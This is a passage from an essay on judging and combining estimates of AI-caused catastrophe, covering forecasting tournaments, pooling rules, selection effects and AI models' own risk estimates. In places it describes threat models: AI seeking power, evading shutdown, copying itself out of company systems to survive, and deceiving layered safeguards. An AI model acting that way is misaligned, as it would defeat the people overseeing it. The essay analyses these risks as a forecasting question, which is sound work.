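Alexander was right to regard both answers on natural pandemics as reasonable readings of history. But the gap between them is almost as large as the gap for engineered viruses, which have no such history. The pattern also depends on the threshold. For natural pandemics that kill more than 10% of humanity, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a median of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for biorisk experts, so the experts were slightly less worried.

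The choice of comparison group can reverse the direction of the correction. A source who puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at 5% is above the superforecasters' median and below the experts'. If a reader adjusts for the whole gap, the source's 50% estimate for AI catastrophe falls to 44% using the superforecasters' median and rises to 68% using the experts'.

Finally, the check detects only a general tendency toward alarm or complacency. A researcher who is terrified of AI but gives ordinary estimates for other catastrophes will pass it, and so will an engineer who is complacent only about the technology they build.

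### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a related method for comparing people who use the same scale differently. King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that mattered to them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, even though Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for about seventy years. The researchers also asked everyone to rate how much say invented people had, based on short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. One described a man without clean drinking water who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

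Someone could test catastrophe estimates in a similar way by asking sources about invented disasters. For example, sources could read about a country where three laboratories study a dangerous virus and have had two leaks in twenty years but no outbreak, then estimate the chance that a leak kills a thousand people in the next decade. Everyone would have the same facts, so differences in private information would matter much less than they do for AI. If the group's median were 10% and the researcher said 20%, the gap would be 0.81 units, and removing all of it would lower the researcher's AI estimate from 50% to 31%. If the engineer said 4%, the same adjustment would raise the engineer's AI estimate from 0.1% to 0.27%.

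The method assumes that respondents judge the invented case in the same way as the real one, and that they all understand the description in the same way. The first assumption is doubtful, because a person who dreads AI may feel nothing about an imaginary laboratory. The second is easier to meet, though a virologist would still read the description differently from a programmer. Nobody seems to have tried vignettes on people who estimate AI risk, though a vignette study would cost far less than a tournament.

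### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The best evidence on whether worried and unworried sources differ in temperament or in the content of their views comes from a project that had them work together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement. The median time spent was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants.

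It hardly changed their estimates. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public were paying more attention to the danger, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

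If the sceptics were simply cheerful people, they should have given lower figures for most bad outcomes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report medians that don't fit this description:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
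| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Severe harm" here means extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human wellbeing. The sceptics thought it nearly as likely as the concerned group did, but expected it much later. They were also more worried about people misusing AI to make life miserable. The medians imply that, if the world reaches 2100 without severe harm, the sceptics saw about a 13% chance of it in the following century, compared with 5% for the concerned group. Temperament probably doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have to make people calm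 about this century and gloomy about the next.

Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI could become dangerous. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected slow adoption and thought an AI would need much better robots before it could kill everyone. The concerned group replied that AI could speed up its own development and act through people or computer networks. The sceptics also thought that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would lead to extinction, while the concerned group thought that most goals would give it a reason to take resources from humans or remove them as a threat.

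The two groups also reasoned differently. A concerned participant called Teshi (the names are pseudonyms) pointed out that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die, while people like Teshi list the things that must go right for it to survive. Each side then multiplies the probabilities on its list. If disaster requires four steps that are each 30% likely, the chance of extinction is 0.8%, but if safety requires four steps that are each 80% likely, the chance of extinction is 59%. Two people in the same mood could differ this much because one treats survival as the default and the other treats extinction as the default.

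Participants also said what would change their minds. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the problem of aligning AI would accept a theoretical solution to it. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics cared more about demonstrations. If evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Estimates that came only from dread or complacency shouldn't change this much in response to a theoretical result or a test.

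However, people may not react as they predict they will. After spending about ten minutes on whether AIs would kill people in two escalating incidents by 2030, concerned participants treated such incidents as one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, their median answer was that the incidents would lower the risk, perhaps because the world would respond. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and the median of 11 people's answers can move a lot when one or two of them change their minds.

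### Could personality still explain the gap?

Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why one group trusts long theoretical arguments and the other trusts historical patterns, but they list personality among the possible reasons. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered emails more readily. The researchers wondered whether sceptics were more conscientious, though superforecasters may simply be used to this kind of work. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, which, like conscientiousness, is a different trait from fearfulness.

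One commenter on the 2022 tournament predicted that participants worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. The commenter thought this might explain why the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions but not on extinction. That is possible, but a disagreement about what AI will do after 2030 would also explain the pattern.

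Neither project reported a personality test, and no published study appears to link experts' optimism, anxiety or neuroticism to their estimates of AI catastrophe. The closest experimental evidence comes from Johnson and Tversky's *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). People who read a short newspaper report of a tragic death gave higher estimates of how often many kinds of misfortune occur, including kinds unrelated to the story. A happy story lowered the estimates by a similar amount. So a passing mood can raise or lower estimates of unrelated risks together, but the participants were estimating how often familiar misfortunes occur, and they hadn't spent weeks studying the question.

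## How should estimates from anxious and untroubled sources be combined?

Nobody yet knows how much to correct one person's estimate for temperament. Combining many people's estimates sometimes avoids this problem, because the anxious ones may be too high by about as much as the untroubled ones are too low. Whether it works depends on which errors the sources share and whose estimates are included.

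### When averaging removes bias

Suppose the well-informed estimate is 5%, fear adds 1 unit to an anxious source's log-odds, and calm subtracts 1 unit from an untroubled source's. The anxious source then estimates 12.5% and the untroubled source 1.9%. Averaging the two in log-odds cancels the biases and gives 5%. With three anxious sources and one untroubled source with these biases, half a unit of upward bias remains and the average is 8.0%. If every source has the same upward bias of 1 unit, the average is 12.5% regardless of how many sources there are.

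Averaging copes better with noise, but only if the sources' errors are independent. If the noise has standard deviation N and any two sources' errors have correlation ρ, the variance left after averaging n sources is

N² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If N is again 1.5 and the sources' errors are independent, averaging 25 sources reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is still 0.86, and adding more sources cannot bring it below 0.82, about what three or four independent sources would achieve. People who think about AI catastrophe read the same books and each other's posts, so their errors are surely correlated to some extent.

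In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. The medians showed weak signs of beating a formula that assumed no change, but not of beating one that extended the current trend.

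But the median did not help when everyone erred in the same direction. Both groups gave AI less than a 9% chance of the olympiad result it achieved in 2025, so no average of the two could have come close. With green hydrogen, both groups expected too much progress rather than too little. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Averaging the two gives $4.00, which is less accurate than the superforecasters' median alone.

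Worried sources may share an error of this kind about AI. In comments on LessWrong, Schubert describes "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how strongly people will react to a danger they can see, and finds some of it in the AI debate. If most worried sources have this habit, consulting more of them won't correct it. Untroubled sources could share the opposite habit of assuming that somebody will step in.

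### Mean, median or log-odds

Suppose five sources give estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The first row of the table shows the combined estimate under each of three common pooling rules, and the other rows show how those results change when the pool changes.

| Pool | Mean | Median | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five estimates | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 90% becomes 99.99% | 25.2% | 5% | 21.0% |
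| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 23.2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Lowest and highest dropped | 8.7% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Only the highest dropped | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Only the lowest dropped | 29.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Three more sources at 50% | 33.3% | 35% | 15.4% |
| Three more sources at 0.1% | 14.6% | 0.55% | 1.3% |

The 90% estimate alone contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. The calmest source's estimate could be a hundred times lower and the mean would still round to 23.2%. The mean is therefore poor at cancelling emotional bias. In the earlier example, where equal and opposite biases produced estimates of 12.5% and 1.9%, the mean is 7.2% instead of 5%.

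The log-odds average treats high and low estimates symmetrically, but it is very sensitive to extreme answers. If the most alarmed source switches from 90% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the result more than triples, though it's hard to imagine evidence that would justify one of those figures and rule out the other. Exaggerating the highest or lowest estimate doesn't change the median.

The log-odds rule can't be applied to an answer of zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares several pooling methods on the tournament's forecasts, excludes zeros. Excluding them does little harm in a large tournament where few people answered zero, but in a pool of five, leaving out the calmest source raises the log-odds average from 6.1% to 15.7%. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on which number the reader picks.

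The choice between the mean and log-odds also depends on why the sources disagree. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If one expert is right and the listener can't tell which, each figure gets equal weight and the answer is the mean, 5.5%. If both are making noisy estimates of the same figure, and are as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the log-odds average, 3.2%, is the better guess.

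Disagreement about AI comes partly from noise and partly from different pictures of the world. Two people who both regard survival as the default may differ because of noise, but someone who regards extinction as the default has a different picture, and the two pictures can't both be right. A reader who thinks the disagreement comes mostly from different pictures should lean towards the mean, even though the highest estimate can strongly affect it. It is safest to calculate the result under all three rules. When the results are as far apart as 5% and 23%, the choice of rule matters more than any plausible correction for mood.

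### Trimming

Trimming means dropping the most extreme estimates and averaging the rest. Dropping 0.1% and 90% from the five estimates lowers the mean from 23.2% to 8.7% but barely changes the log-odds average.

Most of the evidence for trimming comes from work on forecasts that give a whole range of possible values, such as next month's number of deaths. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes a "trimmed opinion pool" for such forecasts. When forecasters disagree about where the middle of the range is, averaging their ranges produces one that is too wide. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) cites research showing that dropping the outer forecasts can correct this. A catastrophe estimate is a single probability with no range to narrow, so the finding doesn't directly apply.

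Trimming can still be justified as protection against people who answer carelessly or want to make a point, but the reader should decide how many estimates to drop from each end before seeing whose they are. Dropping only the 90% estimate as hysterical lowers the log-odds average from 6.1% to 1.9%, and dropping only the 0.1% estimate as complacent raises it to 15.7%. A reader who trims by intuition will probably drop whichever end is further from their own view. A dropped source may also be the only one who has seen the unreleased model.

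### Extremising

Extremising instead pushes the pooled estimate further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. There is a good argument for doing this even when the sources disagree.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses a coin to show how averaging experts' estimates can give too cautious an answer. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert should now put the chance of heads at 2/3, so their average is 2/3 too. Someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4. The average is lower because each expert has only half of the evidence. If both had watched the same flip, 2/3 would be correct, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) advises extremising less (pushing the average less far from the prior) when experts' information overlaps.

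Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a reason for extremising that applies to the mean. If the right answer is 99%, people can overshoot it by at most one point but undershoot it by many, so random errors move the mean towards 50%. They found that extremising made forecasts of international events more accurate. In later data they found cases where the best multiplier was below 1, presumably because those forecasters had been far too extreme.

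Other work supports extremising on ordinary questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a pooling formula with one adjustable number and used data from more than 1,300 experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites their paper as evidence that extremising works in practice. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that, when forecasters differ in how much they know, extremising their average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

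For AI catastrophe, the first problem is which way to push the pooled forecast. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for pushing it away from the base rate, meaning how often such events usually happen, rather than away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days. If several forecasters with separate information all say 40%, they have all found reasons to expect rain, so the pooled forecast should go above 40%. Pushing away from 50% would lower it instead.

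The five estimates have a log-odds average of 6.1%. With a multiplier of 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their method, pushing that average away from 50% gives 0.1%. If everyone started from a base rate of 1%, pushing it away from 1% instead gives 52%. The result therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows.

Shared information is the other difficulty. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it weakens the case for extremising and can even reverse it, so that the pooled estimate should move back towards the base rate. They fitted their method to large datasets of mortgage defaults and faulty used cars. There are no resolved cases of AI catastrophe to fit it to, so a reader does better to leave the pooled estimate unadjusted.

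### Who is in the pool

The last two rows of the table show how much the result depends on who was asked. Adding three anxious sources who each estimate 50% raises the log-odds average from 6.1% to 15.4% and the median, which was robust to exaggeration, from 5% to 35%. If the three are colleagues who formed their views together, the reader has learned very little about AI from them. Three untroubled colleagues who each estimated 0.1% would have had a similar effect in the other direction.

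One remedy is to average within each group first and then across the two groups. Suppose the sources at 0.1%, 1% and 5% are untroubled and those at 20% and 90% are anxious. In log-odds, the untroubled group averages 0.8% and the anxious group 60%, and the midpoint between them is 9.9%. Adding the three anxious sources at 50% now lowers the result only to 8.9%, because 50% is below the anxious group's average. Adding the three untroubled sources at 0.1% instead would lower it to 6.1%.

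Giving the two camps equal weight keeps the larger or more talkative one from dominating the result, but it assumes that their biases are equal and opposite. If fear raises the anxious camp's estimate by 1 unit and calm lowers the untroubled camp's by only 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.3 units too high. Equal weighting also assumes that both camps are equally well informed, and if there are two anxious sources and three untroubled ones, it gives each anxious source more influence than each untroubled one.

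Sorting people into camps is also harder than it looks, and a single judgement about one person's mood can change the combined estimate by more than half. If the reader decides that the source at 5% is fairly worried and moves them to the anxious camp, the combined estimate drops from 9.9% to 3.8%. Few people would expect a drop, but it happens because the 5% was the highest estimate in its old camp and is the lowest in its new one, so both camp averages fall.

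Sorting by temperament can also hide sorting by knowledge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned and sceptical camps, which finished at 20% and 0.12%, were also, with few exceptions, experts on one side and superforecasters on the other. Equal weights give 1.7% in log-odds. Doubling the weight of the concerned group gives 4.0%, and doubling that of the sceptics gives 0.7%. Someone who thinks they are balancing fear against calm would really be deciding how much specialist knowledge should count against general forecasting skill. (The mean of the two groups, for comparison, is 10.1%.)

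A reader would learn more by comparing anxious specialists with untroubled specialists, and anxious forecasters with untroubled forecasters. If the gap in their estimates disappears within each profession, temperament wasn't causing it. A reader could also weight sources by past accuracy where their records are long enough.

### Who forms an opinion, and who gives it

Averages can only include estimates that people make public, and the people who do so are unrepresentative. Those who think AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI safety and write about it. Schubert points out that people who expect little from AI, good or bad, take less part in the debate, so their views are less visible. The published estimates a reader collects may well come from the people who care most about AI.

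Selection also affects who hears the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's explanation of how this happens. People who hear an unusual claim listen to a first round of arguments, and those who aren't persuaded leave. The rest raise objections and hear replies, and again some leave. After several rounds, nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments believes the claim, because only people who found the earlier arguments convincing stayed to hear them.

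Selection alone could produce strong agreement among people who hear a whole argument. Suppose 1,000 people start on a five-step argument, and at each step 80% of those still listening are convinced and the rest leave. About 410 reach the last step and 328 accept it, so 80% of the people who have heard the whole case believe it, although about two-thirds of the original group rejected it somewhere. Believers can truthfully tell any of those 672 people that most listeners accepted the step they rejected. This would happen without fear or bad faith, and whether or not the conclusion was true.

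In a comment on the post, Raemon wrote that he had doubted the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. Over four years he read the critics, including Hanson, and became more confident in the case because their objections were poor and they hardly seemed to understand the main points. He thinks some more recent critics have understood the case, but they haven't convinced him that the danger is small. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but said the selection effect is strong and very hard to remove, so arguments can provide only limited evidence.

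Another participant, 1a3orn, suggested that a movement with weaker early arguments could face fewer good objections to its later ones, because the best critics leave sooner. A rude leader could have the same effect, since fewer people would read and refute the leader's arguments. Despairing prose might also put critics off, although nobody in the discussion tested either idea.

People disagree about how far this has tilted the debate about AI. A small community has spent two decades refining the case for catastrophe, and its members can earn a living from it. Sceptics mostly glance at the case, find it absurd and return to their own work, so nobody spends years building the best possible reply. But AI companies and their investors have far more money than the safety community and an obvious interest in good arguments that AI is safe. Machine-learning researchers are numerous and well placed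 to find such arguments, and for many years those who talked about extinction risked looking like cranks to their colleagues. Yudkowsky himself began by trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible, so initial pessimism can't explain his view.

AI companies also select for calm, because an engineer who becomes frightened may resign, as Coxon did, and those who remain will on average be more comfortable with the work. Some people join because they are worried, which has the opposite effect. Staff opinion at an AI company is therefore no more neutral a sample than opinion at a safety institute.

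Nobody knows how large this selection effect is, so it doesn't justify subtracting a fixed amount from either side's estimates, but it is a reason to prefer estimates from people whom someone else chose to ask. The AI Impacts survey approached published machine-learning researchers whether or not they had shown any interest in catastrophe, and their median estimate was 5%. They could decline to answer, but the survey still reached many people who would never have volunteered a number on X. A reader weighing an argument can ask people who rejected it which step failed to convince them. Their objections may be poor, as Raemon found, but they deserve a proper answer even if most believers accepted that step easily.

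### Do AI models offer a judge without temperament?

Language models have no childhood anxieties or careers to protect, and by some measures they now forecast as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a process for finding and filtering news. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. The questions also resolve quickly, so a high score is little evidence that a system can forecast events in 2050. Superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so matching them is only a limited reason to trust a system's forecasts on this subject.

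In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which collects probabilities of various disasters from four leading models every week and takes the median. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The first results can be compared with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity.

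| Outcome | AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 was three times the experts'. Their estimates don't seem more pessimistic in general, though. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves about 2.5% for everything else by 2050 for the models and 2.2% for the experts, although subtracting medians is only a rough guide. By the usual test for temperament, the models' higher estimate looks specific to AI.

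The pool of AI models is small and lacks variety, with all four coming from Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The models also draw on what people have written, and one that searches the web for the chance of an AI catastrophe will soon find the expert panel's answer, or Hubinger's.

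In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Kauk thinks the models probably echo human writing, which would make their agreement less impressive than if each had worked out the answer alone. Their training data probably includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. More may have done so in reasoning that he didn't analyse. Further training to make models behave as their developers want may also have narrowed the range of answers. Models could therefore give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

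If Kauk is right, the models have the same selection problem. They learned from people who wrote about AI catastrophe, who may have been more worried than people who never mentioned it. Counting the models as separate sources would make this much worse. Adding all 241 of them at 10% to the pool of five people would bring the log-odds average to 9.9%, and the five people's own estimates would barely affect it.

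A few of the results are harder to explain as repetition of human writing. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best guess but raised the upper end of its uncertainty range. Perhaps the more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or perhaps their estimates reflect more of what worried people write. Newer models' estimates were also closer together, which could come from better judgement or from more similar training data.

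Kauk put the question to each model five times at the same setting and found that only about half of the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models or settings. The rest was noise, so it is better to ask a chatbot for its p(doom) several times and average the replies. To test whether models' estimates are independent of published ones, Kauk suggests training some models without any published estimates and checking whether they still give 10%.

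## Does the reasoning survive restatement in neutral words?

A reader can check an estimate by restating the source's argument without emotive language, keeping its premises, evidence and conclusion, and working out what number it supports. Correcting or averaging estimates doesn't test the arguments behind them. Emotion doesn't make an argument wrong, but strong language or a relaxed tone can make a missing step hard to notice. If the restated argument supports roughly the stated number, the source's mood matters much less. If it doesn't, the reader knows which part of the estimate they would have to take on trust.

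### The procedure

1. Write down what the source says will happen, by when, and how likely they think it is. If they give no date or number, leave a blank.
2. List the premises and the evidence for each, including unstated premises that the conclusion needs.
3. Replace emotive words with descriptive ones. "Reckless" might become "released before the company finished its safety tests". "Kill" can stay, because it is the plain word for what the source expects.
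4. Mark any step that disappeared when the wording changed.
5. Give each remaining step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.
6. Multiply the probabilities and compare the result with the stated number.
7. Ask the source, or someone who shares the source's view, whether the restatement is fair.

The probabilities in step 5 are the reader's own, so a mismatch in step 6 doesn't prove the source wrong. If the source also gives a probability for each step, the reader can compare the two sets to see where they disagree.

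### An alarmed text and a dismissive one

Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. His most emotive claim was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives". In neutral words, the two companies keep developing a technology that some of their staff think could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk.

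The accusation survives restatement, but it loses the hint that the odds are bad, which "gambling" conveys without evidence. Most people would object to a 1% chance of dying in someone else's experiment, so the phrase could be fair whether the risk is 1% or 60%. A reader can therefore accept the accusation without learning how large the risk is.

The rest is testimony about what insiders believe. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon, added a number (more than 10% within a decade) and a reason, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. To get from that reason to extinction by 2036, a reader has to add several steps. Here they are with made-up probabilities for three readers:

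| Step, assuming the ones above it | Doubtful reader | Undecided reader | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence by 2036 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Its makers have no reliable way to align it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| People permanently lose control of it | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| It kills everyone by 2036 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 0.4% | 7.5% | 36% |

The missing plan is relevant mainly to the second row. Even if Hubinger convinced all three readers that this row was certain, their results would be 1.2%, 15% and 45%. His premise is compatible with estimates of 1% and 40% as well as his own 10%.

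The programmer Armin Ronacher responded to the same week's news in *P(doom)* (2026). He doubts that AI will cause human extinction, and thinks humanity wouldn't have "much to worry about" even if nobody slowed down. That phrase could mean a 0.01% chance of extinction or a 2% chance. He does worry a great deal about what AI does to people.

He finds the idea of pacing AI development "absolutely hilarious". In neutral words, he objects that only two companies matter at the moment, that they have a common origin, and that the outside evaluator proposed by Anthropic's chief executive has strong ties to both. This is a reasonable criticism of the proposed oversight, but the ridicule makes it feel like a reason to doubt the danger. The criticism doesn't make extinction less likely, and poor oversight would presumably make it more likely.

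In a passage that does concern the danger, Ronacher says he thinks AI agents are nowhere near breaking into AI companies' systems and copying themselves to other computers in order to survive. He adds that this is possible, and that the companies' care in guarding their intellectual property is probably the main thing preventing it. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can fail to see what their own systems are doing.

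These premises support a low probability for the next year or so. They give weaker support for a low probability in a future where nobody slows down, because the main barrier depends on companies that may not notice when it fails. Ronacher also wants companies to be required to release their models for anyone to download, which would remove that barrier. He could reply that people with equally powerful models would keep each other in check, since he compares open models to nuclear deterrence, but that is a separate premise and needs its own probability. On its own, the passage fits a long-run estimate of 0.1% about as well as one of 5%.

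### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a good model for steps 5 and 6. He split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
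| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Someone who thinks 5% is absurdly high or low can point to the row they reject. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

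Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a number that is too low, partly because small errors compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's probabilities by a tenth, with the last capped at 100%, increases the result from 5.1% to 8.7%. People often hesitate to say 98% or 99%, and with enough steps that caution alone can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%.

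When people estimate the chance of a later step, they also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 9%. But if an AI that can deceive one can usually deceive the other, the chance is close to 30%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had imagined six stages and given him an even chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than even.

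The third problem is that a chain describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's six steps leave out cases where people deliberately use AI to kill, so someone who wants the total risk from AI has to add the risk of those.

The bias reverses if someone lists the steps needed for survival, as the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration tended to do. A reader can guard against both errors by calculating both ways, or by merging steps and checking whether the answer changes. If merging two steps doubles the result, the original figure depended on how the reader divided the story into steps.

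### Would the other side accept the restatement?

A reader who finds a source hysterical may weaken its argument when restating it in neutral words. The ideological Turing test is a check on this. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version at Econlib (2011) after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but not the reverse. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan considered it a sign of objectivity to be able to state opposing views as well as their supporters do.

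*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) turned the idea into an experiment. It recruited 600 people from opposite sides of British disputes over veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another group then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitation at least as much as with reasons from people who really held the view. It found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

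Other results on political understanding are mixed. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study of 1,648 people that was also encouraging. But another Econlib post describes a 1972 study in which supporters and opponents of the Vietnam War wrote statements for each other's side. Both groups rejected more of the statements their opponents had written for them, often as too extreme. Someone restating a source's view could make the same mistake by turning a frightened source's "AI could kill everyone" into "AI will certainly kill everyone", or an untroubled source's "the risk is small" into "there is no risk".

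Brand and colleagues' pass mark suits catastrophe estimates better than Caplan's chat room, where a convincing impostor has to copy the other side's tone. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to write like a liberal reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He attributed this partly to leaving out aggressive rhetoric and partly to readers knowing who he was. A neutral restatement leaves out such rhetoric on purpose, so it is better to ask worried people whether they agree with its content than whether it sounds like them.

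The exercise may also change the reader's view. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue either their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue. Arguing the opposite side reduced hostility and shifted people's positions. A reader who carefully restates only the frightened source, or only the calm one, may move towards that source's view for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the argument.

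### Does emotive wording change readers' judgement?

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested whether changing an argument's emotional intensity while keeping its content much the same affects how convincing people find it. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue, but one was emotional and the other was not. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite the emotional argument with less emotion and the plain one with more. People judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, both before and after the rewriting. In a check of 50 rewrites, people gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for how well the content was preserved, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences.

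In most cases the change made no difference. The share of unchanged judgements ranged from 54% to 62% across the five sets of arguments. When judgements did change, the direction depended on the kind of argument:

| Arguments | Effect of more emotion |
|---|---|
| Three sets of parliamentary debates | More often made an argument more convincing, by about 8 percentage points on average |
| English online arguments | Helped and hurt about equally often, at roughly 18% each |
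| German arguments on health, law, finance and politics | Helped in 14% of cases and hurt in 30% |

Chen and Eger suggest that emotion did badly in the last set because its topics called for factual evidence. Estimates of AI catastrophe also call for evidence, but people often present them in something closer to a political speech. A reader therefore can't assume that fear has made an argument seem better than it is, because it may instead have put them off a good one.

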